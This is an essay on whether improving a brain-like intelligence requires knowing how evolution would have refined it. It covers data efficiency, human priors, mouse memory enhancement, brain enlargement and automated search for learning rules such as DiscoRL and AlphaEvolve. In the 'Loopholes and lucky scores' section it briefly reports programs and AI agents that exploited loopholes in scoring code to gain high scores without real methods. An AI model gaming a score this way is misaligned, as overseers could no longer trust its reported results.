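*E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and *A* and *B* are constants. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited data. When developers divide computing power optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. It would therefore need about 8.5 times less data, since 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

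Patel rounds this to ten. *Scaling hypothesis 2*, a discussion on LessWrong, makes the same calculation and compares the result with a gap of a thousandfold to a millionfold. This is a good argument that simply enlarging today's models won't close the gap. The argument doesn't cover other ways of training, because the formula describes models that all learned by much the same method.

Knoche believes that most of the gap between the data people need and the data networks need comes from unfair comparisons, usually between a person with years of experience and an untrained network. Patel contrasts the 20 hours of practice a teenager needs to learn to drive with the far larger amount of data used to train self-driving cars. Knoche replies that the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning how the world works. Patel had allowed for this, and still puts the difference at a thousandfold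 or more. Knoche adds that a car's network must be far smaller than a brain to fit on the car's computer, so it needs more data.

### Taking away what people already know

If prior knowledge explains people's advantage, they should lose that advantage when the knowledge stops being useful. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this with a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and takes a key to a door. They changed how the game looked but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, without instructions.

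| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects are plain blocks of colour | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Objects look misleading, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Background looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Ladders and platforms all look different from one another | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
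| All visual clues about objects hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the last version, people explored almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay to encourage people to finish. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

The assumptions that helped people most were very general: that distinct objects are worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. Infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and group similar things by three to five months, but they recognise particular objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The genome is therefore more likely to supply the general assumptions, though infants could also learn a basic notion of objects in two months.

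People kept a large advantage over AI even when they could not recognise the objects. The AI systems of the time could not finish this game, so Dubey and colleagues compared them with people on a smaller one. People needed about 3,000 key presses for the normal version and 6,500 when the objects were unrecognisable. A learning program needed about 4 million for each version, roughly 600 times as many as people needed with unrecognisable objects. But people still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left, and nobody has measured how they would do without any such knowledge.

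Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In a simple game with a robot and a princess, people went straight to the princess and missed the hidden rewards. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Giving machines prior knowledge

The opposite experiment is to give machines some prior knowledge and see whether they catch up. *Language and Experience* (2025) tested people and programs on ten new games, with ten lives for each game. The typical person solved nine. A program with built-in ideas about how games work solved all ten, while a standard learning program without prior knowledge solved no levels. With the right assumptions, a machine can learn as quickly as a person, at least when its programmers know what kinds of rules to expect.

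Language models get their prior knowledge from training. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models games that 32 people had played in a brain scanner, with all objects reduced to colours. Most of the models took about as many steps as people to work out how to win a level. They solved fewer levels (65% for the best model, 75% for people) and were slower to repeat a win because some of them copied their first route exactly, including detours.

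Later models have done better. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on 20 invented text games with rules that contradict common sense, such as one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. The best player's peak score was 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and an average of 79.1 for the top three people. Over all attempts, Claude averaged 61.0 and the best player 53.5.

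ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A score of 100% means solving every level in as few actions as people who are new to the game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score by a leading model on the benchmark's semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan.

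These results support Knoche's view of how fast a well-prepared learner picks up something new. They don't answer Patel's question about how people become well prepared on so little data, because the models needed trillions of tokens to become so. For many purposes engineers can avoid that question, much as the Wrights flew without flapping wings. Patel points out that a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

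The substitute works less well where data are scarce. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not taught AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with such an arm. Anyone trying to program the brain's own intelligence would have to reproduce how it learns as well as what it has learned.

Driving offers a possible test. Byrnes agrees that a fair comparison must include a teenager's earlier life, but he says no known general learning algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds. This suggests to him that the brain uses a better algorithm. Knoche agrees that some ideas are missing but doubts that they are exotic, and gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from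 about two years of varied driving experience. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla.

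## Smarter mice, larger brains and the limits of improvement

Even if evolution gave people a better way of learning than engineers have found, someone might still improve on it. According to the improvement claim, they would first have to know how evolution would have refined it. Nobody has a program of a brain to test this claim on, but researchers have altered the brains of living animals, and some learned better afterwards.

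### Mice that remember for longer

In 1999 a team led by Joe Tsien at Princeton University altered mice so that their NMDA receptors kept a feature of young brains into adulthood. The NMDA receptor is a protein at synapses that helps the brain link events that happen together. It opens only if the sending neuron releases a signal while the receiving neuron is already active. Calcium then flows into the receiving neuron and starts a process that can strengthen the connection.

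When the receptor contains a part called NR2B, it stays open longer and lets in more calcium than when it contains the alternative, NR2A. The amount of NR2B falls as a mouse grows up. Tsien's team thought this fall might explain why adults remember less well than the young, so they added a gene that kept the amount high in the forebrain. Flinn (2016), in *Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory*, describes how these mice compared with normal ones:

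| Test | What the mouse has to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New object | Which of two objects it has seen before | Both groups did equally well on the first day, but only the altered mice still remembered after three days |
| Fear | That a particular cage or tone came with a shock | The altered mice froze more after an hour, a day and ten days |
| Unlearning fear | That the shocks have stopped | The altered mice stopped freezing sooner |
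| Water maze | Where a platform lies hidden under cloudy water | The altered mice found it faster in the third and fourth sessions, then the normal mice caught up |

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, produced the same improvement in rats. *Enhancement of physiology via adaptive transcription*, a review of such experiments, reports that old mice also benefit. Tsien's team achieved this by understanding one receptor fairly well, without needing to know why the amount of NR2B normally falls or what evolution might have done with it next.

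Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) found a drawback to the change in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*. The altered mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly than other mice to two injections that cause inflammation. The extra NR2B was active in two areas of the forebrain that process pain. According to *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain*, lasting inflammation raises the amount of NR2B in one of these areas even in normal mice, and drugs that block NR2B make them less sensitive to pain. NR2B therefore seems to help pain persist as well as helping mice remember a maze. This could be why adults have less of it, though nobody has shown that natural selection reduced it for that reason.

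### Was the laboratory mouse a fair comparison?

Ordinary laboratory mice live in bare cages, which may hold back their learning. In a second experiment, Tsien's team put some of their mice in a large box with toys, tunnels and a wheel for three hours a day. After two weeks, NR2B in the normal mice had risen by 250%, and they did as well on the fear tests as the altered mice. The box did not improve the altered mice's results on those tests. It helped both groups on the harder test with a new object, and the altered mice that had used it did best. The gene therefore added to the benefit of the box, but only on that kind of test.

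Wild mice may need the extra gene less than laboratory mice do. Zhao, Toyoda and colleagues (2009), in *Enhanced synaptic long-term potentiation in the anterior cingulate cortex*, compared brain slices from laboratory mice with slices from mice they trapped in a city. The same electrical stimulation strengthened connections by 55% in the laboratory mice and 93% in the wild ones. NR2B carried 6.4% of the NMDA receptors' current in the laboratory mice and 9.3% in the wild ones.

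Zhao and colleagues expected the wild mice to be better learners but did not test their learning. They used only three or four animals of each kind, and the wild ones had different genes and had been stressed by capture a few hours earlier. Still, some of the apparent improvement on evolution may only have restored what mice lose by living in cages.

### Forty-seven ways to improve a mouse's memory

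Changes to genes other than NR2B can also improve memory in mice. Lee (2014), in *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice*, lists 47 genetic changes with this effect, although most changes to genes active in the brain make memory worse. In 26 of the 47, researchers removed a gene or switched it off.

These deletions are puzzling because random mutations break genes all the time. Over millions of years, many mice must have been born without a working copy of one of these genes, yet the species has kept the genes. Either the deletions do harm in the wild or better memory is of little use there. Mutation could hardly produce a few of the deletions, however. For example, one team removed a gene called Dicer1 only from the brains of adult mice, whereas a mouse that inherited the deletion would lack the gene from conception.

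Several of these mice have a clear weakness. Mice without a protein called FKBP12 remember a frightening place better, but they struggle when the platform in a water maze is moved, prefer familiar objects to new ones and repeat the same actions more. In two other kinds, fear fades more slowly after the shocks have stopped. Lee suspects many of the rest have side effects nobody has looked for.

In 2013, Xiaoning Han, Steven Goldman, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues reported injecting newborn mice with human cells that develop into glia, the cells that support neurons and influence their signals. Human glia are larger and more complex than mouse glia, and they spread through much of the forebrain as the mice grew. As adults, these mice learned faster in tests involving fear, mazes and the positions of objects, while mice given extra mouse glia did not.

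Goldman's laboratory later gave mice glia made from the cells of people with schizophrenia, and those mice were more anxious and slept badly. So human glia can help or harm a mouse depending on the donor. The 2013 result is still remarkable, because glia that had evolved to work with human neurons improved learning in mice without any adjustment.

### Algernon's law

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, turned the suspicion that such changes have drawbacks into a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He named it after the mouse that becomes brilliant after an operation and then declines in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. He reasoned that if one mutation could make people much more intelligent without drawbacks, somebody would already have been born with it, and their descendants would have spread it.

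The law is limited to "simple" and "major" improvements because a small gain might spread too slowly to have reached everyone, and a complicated one might need several mutations that do harm until they occur together. Yudkowsky thinks designers could make such changes together, and could use computers and other resources that evolution lacked. They might also accept a disadvantage that natural selection would weed out. Someone who gained an extraordinary talent for one kind of thinking and lost some ability elsewhere might have died young on the savannah but could be very useful today. He regards the law as a warning to engineers, who can get round it only if they plan to.

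The mice with extra NR2B fit the law quite well, but they don't confirm it. To confirm it, researchers would have to release altered and normal mice into the wild and count their surviving young.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn the same idea into a question for anyone who proposes an enhancement: if it would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved that way? They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They define an enhancement as a change that makes some part of a person work better than its normal healthy state, whatever it does to the rest. The challenge helps predict whether the person would benefit overall. They describe three kinds of good answer.

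The first is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, or 60% in a newborn. As Kokotajlo pointed out, a larger brain also makes birth harder. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have reduced both disadvantages, so a drug that slightly increased a baby's brain growth might now do more good than harm.

A trade-off can depend heavily on an animal's surroundings. The University of Glasgow's *'Brainy' mice raise hope of better treatments for cognitive disorders* describes mice in which researchers inhibited an enzyme called PDE4B. The mice were very good at complex tasks and showed little anxiety. Low anxiety does no harm in a laboratory but could make a wild mouse more vulnerable to predators.

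Another good answer is that people want something different from what natural selection favours, which Bostrom and Sandberg call value discordance. Contraception is the plainest example, but they also mention happiness. People soon get used to good fortune and start wanting more, which probably helped their ancestors compete but makes them less content. A treatment that made satisfaction last longer could be good for people even if it would have left their ancestors with fewer children.

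The third answer is that evolution could not produce the change, or has not had time. Living cells can't make silicon chips. Removing the appendix would probably have saved lives, but natural selection could only shrink it gradually, and a smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed. A surgeon can take it out whole. The ability to digest milk in adulthood was useful to people who kept cattle, but it has been spreading for only 5,000 to 10,000 years, and many people still lack it. They can take a pill containing the missing enzyme.

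If nobody can find a good explanation for why evolution did not make a change, the change probably has an effect that nobody has understood. Bostrom and Sandberg recommend great caution in such cases, but they accept that enough testing can justify a change even when its evolutionary background is unknown. They think it helps to know why evolution left something alone, which is a weaker position than the improvement claim that engineers must know what evolution would have done next.

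### Improving a brain that runs on a computer

Bostrom and Sandberg wrote about living people. If the brain were software, all three kinds of answer would be easier to give.

| Kind of answer | In a living person | In a brain run as software |
|---|---|---|
| Changed trade-offs | A larger brain needs more food and a wider birth canal | It needs more computing power and electricity |
| Value discordance | Boredom and hunger pull people away from long projects | The owner may want steady work and have no interest in reproduction |
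| Evolutionary restrictions | Each step has to help at once, using materials that cells can make | Engineers can change many parts together, connect a calculator and restore an old version if the new one fails |

A brain run on computers could have far more energy available than a biological one. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and a 20-megawatt data centre uses a million times as much. Computers would probably run a brain far less efficiently than living tissue does, so the data centre could not run a million copies. But its owner could afford to run a brain that needed more energy than any of our ancestors could have got from food.

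Some drawbacks would remain in software because they come from how a brain handles information, not from its being alive. A learner that retains old lessons more firmly may be slower to notice a change, as the mice without FKBP12 were when the platform moved. Sleep is a harder case. It saves energy, which software would not need to do in the same way, but it also has other functions that scientists do not fully understand, so removing it from a copied brain might add eight waking hours a day or ruin the brain's memory.

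Removing unwanted drives is risky for a similar reason. If Byrnes and Marblestone are right that innate drives guide learning in the rest of the brain, an owner who deleted a brain's curiosity about other people to save time might make it a worse learner. Removing the drive after the brain had matured would do less harm, but adult brains also keep learning.

### Parts that depend on one another

The challenge is strongest where parts have evolved to suit each other. The NMDA receptor is a good example, because brains both strengthen and weaken connections, and the two processes have to balance. *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor for Superior Learning* describes mice with an extra receptor part that combined NR2A and NR2B. Mice whose extra part had the body of NR2A and the tail of NR2B remembered better than normal. Mice with the reverse combination remembered worse,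 even though their connections strengthened more, because they had lost some of their ability to weaken connections. The researchers think weakening irrelevant connections removes background noise and makes a memory clearer.

Lee found the same pattern in other mice. Researchers had measured how much connections strengthened in 38 kinds of mice with better memory, and in 36 of them connections strengthened more than usual. But a second list has 13 kinds in which connections strengthened more and memory did not improve, and 12 of those did worse on at least one memory test. The extra strengthening seems to be part of most improvements in memory, but it isn't enough to produce one.

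Suppose two teams want to improve a brain on a computer. One has a copy that nobody can explain, and makes it worse by turning up the strengthening of every connection. The other knows that strengthening stores a memory and weakening clears away noise, so it adjusts both together. It could also avoid the problem that Wei and colleagues found by leaving the pain areas alone. This second team needs to understand how the parts work together. How those parts evolved might offer clues, but the team would not need to predict their future evolution.

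The first team could still make progress by trying many changes and keeping those that help. But the mice with extra NR2B would have passed a test that measured only memory, and nobody would have thought to look for chronic pain.

### What changed between apes and people

Evolution has greatly improved the human brain in only about five to seven million years, since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. If most of that improvement came from making an existing design bigger, engineers with a working program of the brain would have an obvious reason to try enlarging it first.

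The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to count a brain's neurons by dissolving the tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. By this method, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. That is close to the number expected in an ordinary primate brain enlarged to human weight. Rodent brains scale differently, with neurons getting bigger as well as more numerous, and she calculates that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

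A chimpanzee has roughly six or seven billion neurons in its cortex, and people have two to three times as many. The number of neurons in the whole brain is a poorer guide to intelligence than the number in the cortex. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum and fewer than six billion are in the cortex.

It may take only a small genetic change to enlarge a cortex. Researchers have found several genes or versions of genes that people have and chimpanzees do not, and have tested some of them in animals:

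| Gene | What is different in people | What experiments and medical records show |
|---|---|---|
| ARHGAP11B | A partial copy of an older gene | It makes the cells that produce neurons multiply for longer. Marmoset fetuses with the gene grew a larger and more folded cortex, and mice with it had a larger cortex and more flexible memory as adults |
| NOTCH2NL | Extra working copies of part of another gene | It delays the point at which stem cells turn into neurons, so more neurons form in the end. People who lack the stretch of DNA that contains some of the copies often have small heads, and people with a duplicate often have large ones |
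| NOVA1 | One changed building block in a protein, which Neanderthals did not have | Mice with the human version make different calls |

The mice with ARHGAP11B are the best evidence that enlargement itself helps, since a gene that adds neurons also made their memory more flexible. An extra copy of NOTCH2NL, however, does not usually make people more intelligent, and it raises the risk of autism and developmental delay. Other genes in the same stretch of DNA may be responsible, but a larger head is clearly not always an improvement. NOVA1 shows that some recent changes had nothing to do with size, though changing how mice squeak is very different from producing language.

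### How much genetic information separates us from chimpanzees?

The physicist Michael Nielsen approaches the question by estimating how much evolution had to write. His calculation, in Neural Networks and Deep Learning's *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, goes as follows:

1. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of roughly 3 billion letters, or about 4%.
2. At two bits per letter, the difference comes to 250 million bits.
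3. Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain. Nielsen assumes half, which is 125 million bits.
4. English text contains about one bit of information per letter, so this is equivalent to 125 million letters, or about 25 million words.

That is around 30 times the length of the King James Bible. No one person could master so much, but a large group of specialists might, and Nielsen sees this as a reason for optimism about understanding the brain. The true figure is probably much smaller, because most differences in DNA have little or no effect and about half of them arose in the chimpanzee lineage.

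Nielsen raises the possibility that the human brain is just a "minor upgrade" to a chimpanzee's, because apes can already do a lot of what makes thinking possible. He guesses, though, that the most interesting principles are in the part that differs. We can't tell from the calculation which view is right, because a small amount of DNA could contain one important new idea, and thousands of minor adjustments to skin, teeth and digestion could take up a large amount.

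He also describes an experiment that makes enlargement more plausible. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That part developed a rough version of the layout found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to tell where a light was flashing. If a piece of cortex can learn to handle whatever signals reach it, an animal that grows more cortex may be able to use the extra tissue without a new design for each task. But the ferrets' sight was probably poor, and the experiment tested only its crudest features.

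Brain enlargement probably explains much of human intelligence. The extra neurons are easy to see, a single gene can add some of them, and there was little time for a completely new kind of brain to evolve. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Neanderthals had brains as large as ours. Bostrom and Sandberg also give a correlation of only about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability among living people, so size accounts for about 11% of the variation in ability. Language and culture also let each generation build on what earlier ones learned, so a modest change in the brain could eventually have produced a very large difference in what people can do.

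### Was human intelligence still rising?

The evolutionary optimality challenge depends on selection having had time to find the available improvements. Some people who favour genetic enhancement reply that human intelligence was still increasing when civilisation began. Brains had roughly tripled in size over the previous few million years, which is fast for evolution. Once people could build farms and cities, technology advanced far too quickly for their genes to keep up. It would be a strange coincidence if intelligence had peaked at exactly the level needed to start civilisation. More likely, humans were among the least intelligent creatures that could have started it.

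The origins of farming fit this story only partly. People lived in the Fertile Crescent for at least 40,000 years before they grew crops there. Then about ten isolated groups around the world started farming within several thousand years. They can hardly all have become more intelligent at once, so the milder and steadier climate after the last ice age is a better explanation. But that ice age began about 115,000 years ago, and the climate does not explain why nobody farmed before then. People may have become more intelligent during the ice age, or they may have needed that long to build up the necessary knowledge and tools.

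Direct evidence of a continuing rise is mixed. Skulls show that brains grew over millions of years, but average brain size has not increased in about the last 30,000 years, and some researchers think it has fallen. Comparisons of ancient and modern DNA suggest that, in some populations, variants linked to higher intelligence became more common after farming began, and that their frequency has changed much less in the past 2,000 years. Those links come from tests of people alive today, so the variants' effects in early farmers are uncertain.

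Useful variants can certainly take a long time to spread. Suppose one gives its carriers slightly more surviving children, by a fraction *s*. Its odds, meaning the number of copies with the variant for each copy without it, are multiplied by 1 + *s* in every generation. To get from 0.01% of the population to half, the odds have to rise from 1 in 9,999 to even, which takes about 9.2 ÷ *s* generations:

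| Advantage | Generations | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 230,000 |
| 10% | 92 | 2,300 |

Bostrom and Sandberg give these figures for a recessive variant, but the formula assumes that a single copy helps. A variant that helped only people with two copies would take roughly a thousand times longer to spread when it starts out this rare. Small improvements to the brain could therefore exist in a few families today and still take hundreds of thousands of years to reach everyone.

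Yudkowsky holds that the brain is both changing and at a local optimum, meaning that the major mutations within easy reach have already happened and only slow improvement remains. He also thinks that the newest parts of human intelligence have had little time to become interdependent. If so, they should be easier to alter safely than older machinery such as the NMDA receptor.

The reason brains stopped growing matters for anyone who wants to enlarge one on a computer. If evolution ran out of time, further growth would still bring gains. If hunger and difficult births stopped it, a brain in software would have neither problem. Bostrom and Sandberg favour this second explanation, because selection for heavier brains was weak even while brains were growing quickly. Nobody has ruled out a more discouraging possibility, that the design itself works poorly above a certain size, for example because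 distant parts can no longer coordinate.

Byrnes imagines engineers who have worked out the brain's learning algorithm and rewritten it to run efficiently. Without enlarging the brain, they could then change its motivations, drop the sense of smell to save computing power and adjust its structure in other ways. He thinks it plausible that all this would yield less than a tenfold gain for the same amount of computing, because the brain's algorithm may already be close to the best possible. He has not calculated this figure, but he expects the algorithm to be understandable and has no special reverence for evolution's work.

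He expects far more from greater computing power, which would allow a larger brain, longer training and faster thought. A copy of a brain that nobody understood would be harder to improve in this way, since random changes would mostly break it and extra neurons would have no place in its existing wiring. Engineers who understood the learning algorithm could start again with a bigger cortex and let it learn. Byrnes expects people to try, for example, a cortex with ten times the usual number of neurons, a much bigger step than the two- or threefold increase that separates us from chimpanzees.

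## Learning rules found by automated search

Enlarging the cortex would not change the brain's learning algorithm. Engineers who do not know how evolution would have refined that algorithm could still change it with an automated search, in which a computer generates many candidate designs, tests them and keeps the best. Thompson evolved a chip circuit this way, and researchers have since searched for learning rules, the procedures by which a program changes with experience, the same way.

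### Starting from empty programs

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes an early search that began with empty programs and a list of basic mathematical operations. The computer changed the programs at random, tested how well they learned, and kept copying the better ones. The search eventually produced a neural network that learned by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting each connection in the direction that reduces the error.

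The search also found tricks that suited particular tasks. When a program was likely to memorise its examples, the search found something like dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Programs that had to learn quickly began with large adjustments and made them smaller as they went. Researchers could easily explain both tricks because people had already invented them.

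### A learning rule from 57 video games

The main example is DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning rule found by a computer and described in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind. An ordinary rule, such as temporal-difference learning, specifies what a program predicts and how it corrects its predictions. In DiscoRL, the learning programs, called agents, also make extra predictions that have no meaning at the start. A separate neural network, the meta-network, takes each agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and computes how the agent should change.

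The meta-network is the learning rule. It starts with random numbers, so at first it teaches the agents nothing useful. Two loops, one inside the other, improve it:

1. **The inner loop.** Hundreds of agents play different games, and each one learns by the rule in the shared meta-network.
2. **The outer loop.** The computer estimates how well the agents are doing and calculates how each number in the meta-network affected this. It then adjusts those numbers so that agents learn better.

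A much simpler learner shows how the outer loop works. Suppose the right answer is 0, the learner's first guess is 1, and its rule is to reduce the guess by a fraction *f*. If *f* is 0.2, the new guess is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.64.

For any *f*, the error after one step is (1 − *f*)². Calculus gives the slope of this formula as −2(1 − *f*), which is −1.6 when *f* is 0.2. The slope is negative, so a larger *f* would have reduced the error. The outer loop therefore raises *f*, in this example by a quarter of the size of the slope, and starts again with a new learner:

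| Round | *f* | Guess after learning | Error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.4 |

By the third round, a new learner ends up with a sixteenth of the error, and nobody had to work out a good value for *f*. DiscoRL adjusts a whole network instead of one number, and it uses the agents' rewards instead of a known answer.

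The search found the first version, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its agents averaged 13.86 on those games, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This beat every existing human-designed rule, including the one behind DeepMind's own MuZero. The search took about 600 million steps of play per game, roughly as much as three ordinary experiments on the same games.

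A rule could score well by exploiting peculiarities of Atari games, so the team also tested Disco57 on games not used in the search. It beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels each time. Its score in NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, would have placed third among more than 40 teams in a 2021 contest, even though Disco57 lacked the specialised knowledge of the game that the top teams had built in.

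The search produced a second version of the rule, Disco103, using the Atari games, the ProcGen games and 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Oh and colleagues found that adding more varied and difficult games to the search produced a stronger rule. The rule also worked for agents much larger than those used in the search.

### How much of the rule people can explain

The team could partly explain what the extra predictions had come to mean. The predictions carry information about events in the near future, such as a large reward or a change in how undecided the agent will be between actions. This information differs from an ordinary forecast of total reward.

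*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) reports on an earlier rule found by automated search at DeepMind. The search found an alternative to predicting total reward. It also found a way to correct predictions using later ones, which is the central idea of temporal-difference learning. Engineers and a computer search have both arrived at this idea, and evolution may have too, if the standard theory of dopamine is right. That suggests the idea is a good solution to a general problem rather than an accident of how brains evolved.

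But nobody can write DiscoRL as a short set of equations. Anyone who wants to use it needs the numbers in the meta-network, which DeepMind has published for Disco103. Users can run the rule and be fairly confident that it will work on a new game, but they can't rebuild it from an explanation.

DiscoRL is good evidence against a general version of the claim that improvement requires knowing evolution's tricks, although it is not an example of top-down design. Engineers obtained a better learning rule without predicting what evolution would have done. A defender of the claim could reply that the engineers ran a kind of evolution instead. That changes the claim considerably, because someone can run a search without knowing any of evolution's tricks.

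### Language models that rewrite programs

Other searches produce ordinary code, which people can read. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, uses language models to edit programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that a user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a way to score the results. The language models suggest changes, the computer runs and scores each new program, and the better ones become the starting points for further changes.

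Thompson's search flipped bits at random. In AlphaEvolve, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model bases its changes on how the earlier program works and on any expert advice from the user. In 2025, AlphaEvolve made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to search for better ways to learn games with several players. One starting point was counterfactual regret minimisation, a method programs use to learn poker. After each round, the program calculates how much better it would have done with each of the other choices, then makes the more promising ones more often. AlphaEvolve's version, VAD-CFR, reduces the weight of old results faster when these estimates are changing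 a lot.

VAD-CFR and a second algorithm from the search were competitive with the best human designs across a set of 18 games. The researchers then removed parts of the algorithms to see which parts still helped on new games, and simplified what was left. They concluded that AlphaEvolve was most useful for making suggestions that a person could test and simplify. They reported only one run of the search, so another run might produce different algorithms.

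*RLDISCOVER* (2026) gives some evidence that such discoveries are more than luck. It used language models to improve three standard reinforcement-learning programs, and separate searches found similar mechanisms. Some of these mechanisms also helped on other tasks. In one case, the improved program completed a task that the original had failed.

A search can also find learning rules that don't rely on familiar ideas. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search that excluded the standard mechanisms of reinforcement learning. The resulting rules performed competitively on several common tests after researchers tuned their settings. An engineer who can't work out one of evolution's tricks may therefore be able to find a substitute, at least for simple tasks.

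### Why a search can cost less than evolution

Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, warns that relearning everything from scratch would mean repeating much of evolution's computation. Rigby, in *The Bitter Lesson's Btter Lessons*, reports that evolution's computation totaled 10⁵⁰ operations, based on 10³⁰ organisms living at any time for 4.9 billion years. Training a language model takes about 10²⁶ operations, a trillion trillion times fewer.

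The estimate for evolution works out to roughly 650 operations per second per organism. Nearly all of those organisms were microbes with no nervous system, so most of the total had nothing to do with improving brains, and a search for a better learning rule can leave it out.

Automated search can measure learning directly, whereas natural selection responds only to how many young an animal leaves. Suppose a gene for better learning raises an animal's chance of surviving to breed from 50% to 51%. Accidents and disease affect survival too, so a researcher would have to follow about 20,000 animals with the gene and 20,000 without it before the expected difference was twice the typical random variation. An engineer, by contrast, can give two learning rules the same tasks and compare their scores. Oh and colleagues even removed chance from the process so that they could repeat any run exactly.

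Engineers can also use gradients, as DiscoRL's outer loop does. Evolution can favor a mutation only after it has been tried. If a design has a million adjustable numbers, testing a small change to each one separately takes a million runs. A gradient gives the direction to move all of them, often with only a few times the computation of one run. In a search for learning rules, the calculation also has to trace how each number affected the agents' learning. This takes so much computing power that Oh and colleagues had to develop special methods to make it practical.

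Finally, engineers can start a search from an algorithm that already works. *AutoML-Zero* improved an existing algorithm by putting copies of it into the first generation. Someone with a complete program of the brain would have an even better starting point.

But testing changes to such a program could be slow, because a new learning rule shows its full effect only after the brain has learned with it. If a simulated brain needs 20 years of experience to reach adulthood and runs 1,000 times faster than real time, each test would take about a week. Engineers could test many versions at once, but 1,000 successive generations would still take 20 years. To shorten the tests, they would need early signs that predict adult performance, and those signs might be misleading.

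### Loopholes and lucky scores

A search improves whatever its score measures. This works well for games and for the speed of a program, but a score for good judgement, or for everything a healthy brain does, is much harder to write. Even a clear goal can have loopholes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* notes that AlphaEvolve's programs sometimes get a high score by returning an unexpected type of data that confuses the scoring code. Scores can also gradually rise by chance without real progress.

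*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions that AI agents produced for AI research tasks. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several known techniques. Only three, or 1.2%, were new approaches. When agents departed from standard techniques, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the test than to find a new method that worked.

A search may also have to run many times before it succeeds. FunSearch, an earlier system from DeepMind, used a language model to find an improved solution to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest collection of points on a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that only 4 of 140 runs found it. At that rate, an even chance of success takes about 24 runs. This is acceptable when a computer can check every answer, because failed runs waste only time and money, but it would be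 a serious problem if nobody could tell which of 24 altered brains was the good one.

Automated search may also replace an evolutionary trick with one that nobody understands. Thompson's timer is an extreme example, and DiscoRL's meta-network is a milder one. People can test both, but without an explanation they are less able to predict where they might fail.

### Can AI models think of a better method themselves?

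Someone still has to decide what to search for and how. If AI models could make these decisions well, they might improve a learning algorithm without much human help. Epoch AI tested this by asking models to match a recent human invention they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reported that the models fell far short.

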